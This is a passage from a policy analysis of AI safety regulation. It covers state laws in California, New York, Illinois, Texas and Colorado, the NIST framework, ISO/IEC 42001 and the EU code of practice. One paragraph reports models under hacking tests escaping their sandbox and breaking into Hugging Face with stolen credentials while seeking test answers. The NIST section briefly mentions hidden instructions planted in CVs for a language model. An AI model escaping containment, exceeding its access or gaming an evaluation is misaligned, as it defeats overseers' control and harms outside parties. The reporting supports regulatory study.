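Developers may revise their frameworks, so under SB 53 a company can face penalties for breaking a commitment but not for openly withdrawing it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect.

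### New York, Illinois and the missing audits

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under that rule, a regulator could have challenged a release even if the developer had followed its own framework.

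Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

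| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Power to make further rules | Only to accept federal incident-reporting rules | Broad, through a new office in the department |
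| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required |

New York's new office is the most important difference from California's law. The office can write rules as the technology changes, whereas California's legislature would have to amend its law. BillTrack50 notes that large developers must file disclosure statements and help fund the office. The office can also accept federal standards for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk.

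California and New York both considered requiring outside audits but dropped them. An August 2025 summary of SB 53 by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex still included the annual audits from California's earlier draft. A California State Assembly analysis from the following month records amendments to address opponents' concerns. Earlier proposals would also have required a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, according to Steptoe. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. In New York, negotiators removed a similar audit requirement after months of talks in which industry had a strong influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

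Illinois restored the idea with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, which follows the same template but requires large developers to hire an independent third party for an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the United States. The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. The law firm Akerman had pointed out that neither California nor New York yet had a clear way to verify that a developer was following its own framework.

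The Illinois audits will make it harder for a company to break its framework unnoticed. However, auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, so one with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared template as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on regulating through published frameworks.

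### Alleged breaches and unreported incidents

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 appears to have been the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53. The Midas Project and OpenAI agreed that the model had reached OpenAI's High threshold for hacking ability, which no earlier OpenAI model had done.

OpenAI's defence depended on its finding that the model could not work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company has no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because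 SB 53 only requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Neither this complaint nor the later one about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. The attorney general sued OpenAI over its safety claims in November 2026, and the case may give a court its first chance to examine how the company applies its safety rules.

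A more serious incident in July 2026 did not have to be reported. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safety filters switched off. The test environment was isolated from the internet except for one internal service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. OpenAI concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack before OpenAI had connected the attack to its testing.

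KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why SB 53 did not apply to the escape. Under the law, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. A model that deceives its developer can also qualify, but not during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway and said it had contacted law enforcement. At that point only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models escaping containment, which may reflect greater openness than other developers rather than less care.

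In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might partly reflect a wish to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

Such incidents are central to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's account of SB 53's first year, published on 10 November 2026. It observes that models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases, so risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented. It says lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 was meant to help by producing evidence. The paper argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and the Hugging Face attack is a strong reason to do so.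 The state also has to settle how detailed a framework must be and which companies the law should cover.

Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in these choices. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. The state's first public summary of incident reports is due in 2027, so outsiders still know little about what developers have reported.

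California has begun to plan a stricter system. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. On 18 November his administration published recommendations that go much further, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. These are proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether companies continue to write their own thresholds.

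## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide that any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI can apply. NIST, a public agency, wrote it, whereas frontier developers write their own safety frameworks and choose their own thresholds. In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to produce the guide. NIST held three workshops, took public comments on two drafts and released version 1.0 in January 2023.

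### Four functions, applied to a hiring tool

The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, these functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a sentence describing something an organisation should have in place, such as an inventory of its AI systems.

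Suppose a retailer buys a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Under "govern", the retailer makes a senior executive responsible for the tool's risks and trains its recruiters. It also plans what to do if the tool fails and how to retire it safely.

Under "map", the retailer works out what the tool is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. A tool that ranks warehouse applicants well may be useless for ranking applicants for management jobs, and recruiters may stop reading the CVs at the bottom of the list. By the end of this step, the retailer should know enough to decide provisionally whether to use the tool.

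Under "measure", the retailer tests the tool. Say 400 men and 300 women apply, and the tool recommends 120 of the men (30%) and 60 of the women (20%). The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. Under "manage", the retailer decides how to address that gap. It could ask the supplier for a fix, have a recruiter read every CV, or drop the tool.

In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that applies the same four functions to 12 risks. Several would matter if the supplier had built the hiring tool on a language model. The model might invent a qualification when it summarises a CV, which NIST calls confabulation. An applicant might hide instructions to the model in white text, which is a risk to information security. The supplier might switch to a new model without telling the retailer, and the old test results would then no longer apply.

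### No pass mark

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to accept. Two retailers using the same hiring tool could therefore set different limits. One might stop using it if women's selection rate falls below 80% of men's, and the other only if it falls below 60%. If the rate were 67% of men's, the first would drop the tool and the second would keep it, and both could truthfully say that they follow the framework.

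Under the framework, organisations should first look for a limit on risk in existing law or professional guidelines. In hiring, for example, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Where no such guideline exists, the organisation should define a "reasonable" tolerance itself. Frontier developers usually have to do this, because there is no official limit on, say, how much a model may help a novice with biology.

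Users can also choose which parts of the framework to apply. NIST writes that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", so a company that claims to follow it may have adopted all 72 subcategories or only a few. An auditor could confirm that the retailer keeps an inventory, ran its tests and respected its own limit, but could not use the framework to decide whether that limit was good enough.

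NIST had reasons for not setting pass marks. It pointed to a lack of consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and warned that people can game simple measures and that laboratory results may not hold in real use. A single pass mark for both a hiring tool and a cancer scanner would also make little sense. But pass marks for particular uses would be possible, and without them, a company that says it follows NIST is making a claim about its procedures that outsiders can rarely disprove.

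### Revisions since 2025

According to NIST's website, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. One of the framework's six "govern" categories concerns workforce diversity, and the 12 risks in its generative AI profile include information integrity and environmental impacts.

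President Trump also signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are supposed to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some still use "AI".

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment. The draft will replace version 1.0, which NIST had planned to review formally by 2028. NIST's illustration of the new framework shows the same four functions. A further profile, for AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water, was at the concept stage in April 2026.

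A public agency can consult more widely than a company and has no product to sell. But a new government can revise the agency's guide, just as new managers can revise a company's framework. For example, an organisation that built its hiring checks around the diversity category may soon find that the official text no longer includes that category.

### Contracts, regulators and courts

A customer can make the framework binding by writing it into a contract. The federal government is the largest such customer in the United States. In 2024 the Biden administration required agencies to follow minimum practices, partly derived from NIST's framework, when using AI that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025, but still required testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses.

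A supplier that falsely tells a federal agency it has met a contract's requirements can face a fraud claim. Pennsylvania State University agreed in 2024 to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met NIST cybersecurity requirements in defence and NASA contracts. That case was based on a NIST document with 110 specific security requirements. A contract that only required a supplier to follow the AI framework would be much harder to enforce, so a careful buyer would specify tests and limits.

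Regulators can also turn general advice into questions for the companies they supervise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has written a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The headings in OCC (2026) cover many of the same topics as NIST's guide, including governance, suppliers, testing and documentation. Examiners have access to a bank's records and can ask follow-up questions, which gives such guidance more practical force than advice that is only published online.

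A company accused of negligence could offer its use of the framework in court as evidence of reasonable care. But the evidence may also help a rejected applicant, if the retailer's records show that it measured the gap between men and women and did nothing. A company could respond by keeping fewer records, which would defeat part of the framework's purpose. No statute makes the framework the general test of negligence, so its weight would depend on the judge, the expert witnesses and how many similar companies use it.

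### The Texas defence

Texas went further and named NIST's guidance in a statute. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* offers a safe harbour to a company that finds its own violation through internal review, if the company shows that it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or with another recognised framework. A company that finds its violation through red teaming does not have to show this compliance.

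The defence will rarely matter for a hiring tool. Texas forbids a company to develop or deploy AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", and a difference in outcomes between groups is "not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent. The retailer's two-thirds ratio would therefore not prove a violation without other evidence that someone meant to exclude women. A company is unlikely to discover its own intent through a review, though it might discover that an employee or supplier had set the tool up to discriminate.

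The law is lenient in other respects. It presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not they follow the NIST framework, and the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is between $80,000 and $200,000. If a proper risk programme costs a company $500,000 a year, avoiding one such penalty would not pay for it. The defence also applies only to the state's action for penalties, not to a federal discrimination claim against the retailer.

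"Substantially complies" is difficult to apply to a guide that lets its users choose what to adopt. Because the statute refers to the "most recent version", a federal agency can also change a Texas defence without a vote in Texas. If NIST replaces the profile with one that has "SI" in its title, lawyers may argue over whether it is a newer version of the document the statute names. A company would probably not lose the defence on that ground alone, because the statute also accepts another recognised framework.

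### Why Colorado dropped its safe harbour

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have given the framework a larger role. It would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. A company using a hiring tool would have needed a risk-management programme and an annual impact assessment. The law would also have given a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide to state AI laws, describes this defence as a safe harbour covering NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

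Colorado's defence was stricter than Texas's. A Colorado company would have had to fix the violation and comply with a framework, no matter how it had found the violation. Read literally, the Texas defence requires only that the company discover the violation, although the separate 60-day period gives companies a reason to fix it.

The Colorado law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and attempts to amend it in 2025 failed. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that critics thought it would impose heavy costs and deter technology companies from doing business in the state. A working group that the governor set up in October 2025 released a replacement in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word.

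Pressure also came from outside the legislature. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, describes a federal lawsuit against the 2024 law, the state attorney general's decision not to enforce it that summer, and a Trump order challenging state AI laws. Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, less than two weeks after legislators introduced it.

The new law removes the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The reported objections were to the duties, and a defence is of little use without them. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system is used in an important decision and explain an unfavourable result. A rejected applicant can ask the retailer to correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, to have a person reconsider the decision (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).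 Complying with the new law is not a defence to liability under other laws (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so a discrimination claim remains possible.

| | Texas, since January 2026 | Colorado's 2024 law, never in force | Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty for an employer using a hiring tool | Do not discriminate intentionally | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Notify applicants and explain unfavourable decisions |
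| Risk-management programme | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Legal defence linked to NIST guidance | Yes, for violations found by internal review | Yes, if the company also cured the violation | No |

Supporters argue that safe harbours give companies a reason to manage risk before anything goes wrong. Opponents worry that a company can gain legal protection through paperwork alone. The Colorado law would have tested both claims on ordinary business decisions, but the Texas law is unlikely to because so few hiring tools will violate it.

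### The Cybersecurity Framework as a precedent

An earlier voluntary NIST guide gained legal force. In 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to develop a cybersecurity framework for critical infrastructure, and NIST published the first version in February 2014. Companies could ignore the framework, but in 2017 President Trump ordered every federal agency to use it to manage its own cybersecurity risk.

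Ohio followed in 2018 with a defence for private companies. A company sued after a data breach can defend itself against tort claims, such as negligence, by showing that it had and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. NIST's is one of several that qualify. Companies have a year to conform to a revised framework, whereas the Texas AI law provides no such period. Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021, though Connecticut's protects only against punitive damages.

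The cybersecurity guide therefore became compulsory for federal agencies after about three years and a defence in state law after between four and five. The AI framework reached state law faster, since Colorado named it within 16 months of publication, but it has not become compulsory across the federal government in the same way.

Cybersecurity was an easier subject for such laws than AI because a company could connect NIST's broad goals to established technical controls, such as encrypting data or requiring a second proof of identity at login, and an expert witness could check whether the company had them. AI has fewer agreed controls. A company can't switch on a control, as it can with encryption, that stops a hiring tool from treating applicants unfairly or a frontier model from helping an attacker.

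NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile extends its Cybersecurity Framework to risks from AI systems. Although the profile is voluntary, KPMG suggests that regulators and others might use it as a benchmark of diligence. This may be the more promising route to a checkable AI standard, because restricting access to model weights is much more like ordinary computer security than judging a model's behaviour is.

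### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A company that wants outside confirmation can turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Unlike NIST's framework, it sets requirements that a certification body can audit. These cover the company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits it uses to control its AI work.

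A certification body examines the company's documents, interviews its staff and samples its records. A national accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. The company pays for its own audit, which gives the certification body a reason to please the company, but a body that passes everyone risks losing its accreditation.

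Several large AI companies have certificates. Anthropic announced one in January 2025, shortly after Amazon and Google obtained theirs for cloud services. A certificate is good evidence that an organised process existed for the activities it covers. A buyer should read the stated scope, because a company may certify one product and leave out the rest.

A certificate is weak evidence of how safe a model is. If the hiring tool's supplier had one, an auditor would have checked that the supplier had assessed the risk of discrimination, chosen a response and followed it up. The supplier might still pass if it had recorded the two-thirds ratio and accepted it under its own criteria. The same applies to a frontier model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, because the standard sets no maximum score.

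A certificate for a product's safety would need a test method, a limit and a rule for retesting after changes. NIST's framework sets none of these as fixed requirements, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice to the company.

### Which private standards federal agencies prefer

The US government has a general policy on using standards that private bodies write. A 1995 law tells agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be illegal or impractical. The Office of Management and Budget explains how in Circular A-119, which it last revised in 2016. To count as a voluntary consensus standards body, an organisation needs five features:

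- Openness: anyone with an interest can take part, on fair terms.
- Balance: no single interest, such as large developers, dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings and allows time to review drafts.
- Appeals: someone who objects to how the body handled a matter can have the complaint heard impartially.
- Consensus: members reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after considering objections.

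A frontier developer's own safety framework fails the first two criteria. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, would also have trouble with balance, since customers, critics and people harmed by AI do not vote on its work. The committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 is a better fit, because national delegations with varied members comment and vote on drafts.

NIST's own *AI Risk Management Framework* is harder to classify. Its overview page calls the drafting process "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative", but the public could only comment, and NIST decided what to publish. The White House could therefore order whole subjects removed in 2025, which it could not have done to an international standard.

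The five features make a standard fairer and harder for one company to capture, but they do not make it strict, since members who must agree may settle on vague wording. They also take time. International standards commonly need about three years, during which a frontier developer may release several generations of models. An agency can still use a document that lacks these features, but it gives up the main official argument for relying on private rules.

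### How many firms use it, and does it work?

There is little evidence on how widely the framework is used or how effective it is. Organisations do not have to register to use it, and NIST's website gives examples of users but no total. In version 1.0, NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to "future NIST activities" and encouraged users to assess their own progress in the meantime.

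NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework shows how long this gap can last. In 2022, eight years after its publication, the Government Accountability Office reported that federal agencies had determined how widely it was used in only three of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. By then, federal agencies were required to use the framework and following it was a legal defence in Ohio, so lawmakers had recognised it without good figures on how many companies used it or how much it helped.

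Even accurate user numbers would not show whether the AI framework reduces harm. Companies that adopt it may have been more careful from the start, so a simple comparison with other companies could overstate the framework's effect. A better study of hiring tools would follow employers that adopted the framework at different times and compare selection rates and complaints before and after each adoption. Employers hold most of that data and have little reason to publish it.

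## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

American laws refer to voluntary AI guidance in a few places, usually as a defence or as something a company must describe. The EU has a full procedure for incorporating such guidance into its regulation. The AI Act sets legal duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to fulfil them. An entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), calls the code "a co-regulatory instrument". Companies, experts and officials worked on the text, and a public authority approved it and enforces the Act's duties.

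### What the Act requires

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025 a provider has had to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

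Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider must evaluate the model, and assess and reduce risks "at Union level", including risks from developing it. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led work on the code's safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be affected. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or find a better measure. Otherwise, rules meant for a handful of leading developers would also apply to companies with much weaker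 models.

Neither article specifies how thorough an evaluation must be or how much security is enough. According to Interface, a European think tank, detailed rules can be obsolete before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance involves. The Act therefore keeps the duties broad and leaves the detail to a code that is easier to change.

### From draft to accepted code

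Under Article 56, the Commission's AI Office organises the drafting of a code and may invite every provider of general-purpose AI models to take part. Academics, civil society groups and companies that build on these models can also contribute.

The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish their conclusion. They found the 2025 code adequate in the week before the duties took effect, according to the Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*.

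The 2024 text of the Act also allows the Commission to approve a code formally and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Act does not define the phrase, but it probably means that authorities and courts in every member state would have to accept the code as a way of complying, not that companies that have not signed the code would have to follow it. The Commission does not appear to have used this power.

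Article 56 would have let the Commission write common rules itself if no code had been finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found the code inadequate. This gave companies a reason to cooperate, because if they had boycotted the drafting, the Commission would have written rules with less advice from industry.

A second EU code, on marking AI-generated content, appeared in June 2026. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that the code has also passed the adequacy assessment.

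### What a signatory gains

The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers get. In its *General FAQ*, it adds that signatories gain trust by being open about how they comply. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company made under a code.

Meeting a harmonised standard would give a provider stronger legal protection than following the code. Suppose thieves steal a model, and the Commission suspects that the provider's security was inadequate. If the provider had met a harmonised standard for security, the Commission would have to presume that it had fulfilled its legal duty unless there was evidence to the contrary. A provider that had followed the code instead could use that to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission would not have to presume that this was enough.

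| Route | What the provider shows | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | That it meets the standard | Presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers |
| Code of practice | That it follows the code | An accepted way to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard is published |
| Its own method | That its "alternative adequate means" meet the duties | The Commission judges the method case by case |

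Academic papers sometimes confuse the code's legal effect with that of harmonised standards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describe the code as giving a presumption of conformity, a term the Act reserves for harmonised standards. The Act's explanatory text, as reproduced in *Recital 117* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is worded more weakly, stating that providers should be able to "rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance".

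The difference may be small in everyday supervision, because the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for following a code it had declared adequate. The difference would matter more in court, or after an accident at a company that had followed the code fully.

### Who wrote it and who signed

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, missed the Act's May deadline, and delivered the final version on 10 July. AI companies commented on each draft and had separate workshops with the chairs, but they did not write the code.

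The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise, among other things, not to bypass paywalls when collecting training data and to obey websites' machine-readable instructions against crawling. These two chapters are for all providers.

The safety and security chapter is by far the longest and applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must identify and analyse a model's risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. It must complete this process before putting the model on the market and report the results to the AI Office. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists four risks that every signatory must manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking;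 and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also report incidents by set deadlines, such as two days for one that affects critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Seven of the 16 companies that made the White House commitments are on the list, although some of the other nine mainly build products on other companies' models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

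Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so when it signed the code. By signing, it committed to writing one for any model with systemic risk, though it may have to show the full document only to the AI Office.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Both companies must still comply with the Act. Meta has to show that its own methods satisfy all the duties that apply to its models, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright.

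### Two measures that began as company policy

Much of the safety chapter was familiar to the companies that signed it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares the third draft's safety measures with company documents. For most measures, it cites relevant passages from at least five companies. These passages show that the drafters were mostly not inventing new practices, though they do not prove that the companies follow their own policies. The report expressly does not judge compliance.

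The code's first commitment requires signatories to have a "Safety and Security Framework" that divides risks into tiers and describes the safeguards each tier would need. Anthropic's 2023 policy had the same structure, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted before the code existed. FAR.AI's speaker treated "Safety and Security Framework" as another name for the companies' existing frameworks.

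The drafters also added requirements to the original idea. A signatory must estimate when one of its models will reach the next risk tier, state who in the company is responsible for each risk, log changes to the framework, and keep it "at least state-of-the-art". Under California law, a developer can delete a demanding promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons, but a signatory to the EU code that did so would still have to show that the remaining framework was state of the art.

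The code's security measures have a similar history. In 2023 Anthropic committed to protecting its more dangerous models so that attackers not working for a state would be unlikely to steal the weights, and states could do so only at significant expense. The idea was to specify the attacker before choosing the protections, since defending against a criminal gang costs a company far less than defending against a foreign intelligence service. Measure 6.1 of the code makes this a general rule. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a signatory must state which kinds of attacker it aims to keep out, then put in place the protections needed to do so.

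In both cases, the code adopted an existing method but let companies set the limit. Signatories choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they must justify them to the AI Office. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the code for requiring measurable risk tiers without adequately explaining how to put them into practice.

### Who decides what is state of the art

The phrase "state of the art" connects company practice to the law most directly. Article 55 requires evaluation tools that reflect the state of the art, and the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". A company can use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out systemic risk. The practical meaning of such a phrase changes with the technology, even if legislators leave the wording alone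 for years.

Tests for dangerous abilities show how this works. Suppose a model has an independent 20% chance of solving a hacking problem each time it tries. If the tester allows one attempt, the model has a 20% chance of solving it. If the tester allows five, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Testing a model with a single attempt understates the danger, because a real attacker could make five. The code requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's abilities, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that these methods must match what likely attackers could do. Once leading developers routinely test with several attempts, a company that allows only one will struggle to defend its results.

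The same mechanism could lower the standard. If every developer allowed one attempt, each could cite the others to argue that this was the state of the art. Companies would then be setting the legal test of their own conduct. This is a realistic worry because several leading developers have weakened their safety frameworks, and if they all drop a practice, no developer is left as a better example.

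Neither the Act nor the code specifies how to determine the state of the art or settle competing claims about it, as Eder, Oueslati and colleagues point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo written at the Oxford initiative with partners including the think tank The Future Society. They argue that providers' practices alone cannot determine the state of the art, and that academics, civil society and independent experts should help establish it through scientific debate. A method that no company uses could therefore still qualify.

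The memo takes three criteria from EU legal precedent. Applied to the hacking test, they would work roughly as follows:

- **Availability:** the method must be technically feasible, not just an aspiration. Any developer can run a test five times.
- **Proportionality:** its benefit must justify the burden. Five attempts cost about five times as much computing power as one, which is little for a major developer and a test of serious harm.
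- **Verifiability:** independent experts must be able to scrutinise it. Someone with access to the model could repeat the test and compare the results.

Five attempts would meet all three criteria even if every company allowed only one. German law supports this reasoning. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor, the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished the "generally recognised rules of technology", which most practitioners already follow, from the more demanding "state of the art", which can go beyond common practice. EU courts are free to interpret the AI Act differently, but the German distinction shows that "state of the art" need not mean whatever most firms do.

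Someone still has to decide which methods are current. Eder and colleagues propose that the AI Office monitor gaps in current practice and that anyone be able to submit evidence of better methods. The Office would then publish formal assessments with help from the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Without these assessments, the argument would have little practical effect, because a company accused of using an outdated method could reasonably reply that nobody had told it what the current one was.

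The AI Office has not adopted this procedure, but official guidance is beginning to accumulate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who manages risk inside a company. It distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and giving assurance that the system works. It links these roles to best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist, so practice from outside AI can also shape what regulators expect of AI developers.

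The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world "remains limited". For some risks, the state of the art may not be very good, and better rules for identifying the leading method would not show that it prevents harm.

### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Under the code, independent external evaluators must normally test a model with systemic risk, in addition to the company's own staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the company's duty to give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and protect confidential information. These requirements are much more specific than the White House promise of external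 red teaming, which did not mention access.

Under one of two exceptions, a company can skip external evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been properly assessed. This spares the company from paying for a full set of tests on a minor update. But the company makes the comparison itself, and relies on the same internal tests that an external evaluator would have checked.

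The other exception applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite looking early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test a frontier model for help with biological weapons, so a real shortage is plausible. But a company could also make its search fail by offering a low fee or an impossible timetable. The AI Office would have to look at the terms offered to tell whether the shortage was real.

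The term "independent" also needs a definition, because the company usually chooses and pays the evaluator. In July 2026 the AI Office presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The experts suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. The proposal is not final, but a published score would make it harder for a company to present a sympathetic consultant's evaluation as independent.

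These evaluators test the model. Their role does not require them to audit whether the company follows the rest of its framework, which auditors in Illinois will have to do.

### Diluted or overreaching?

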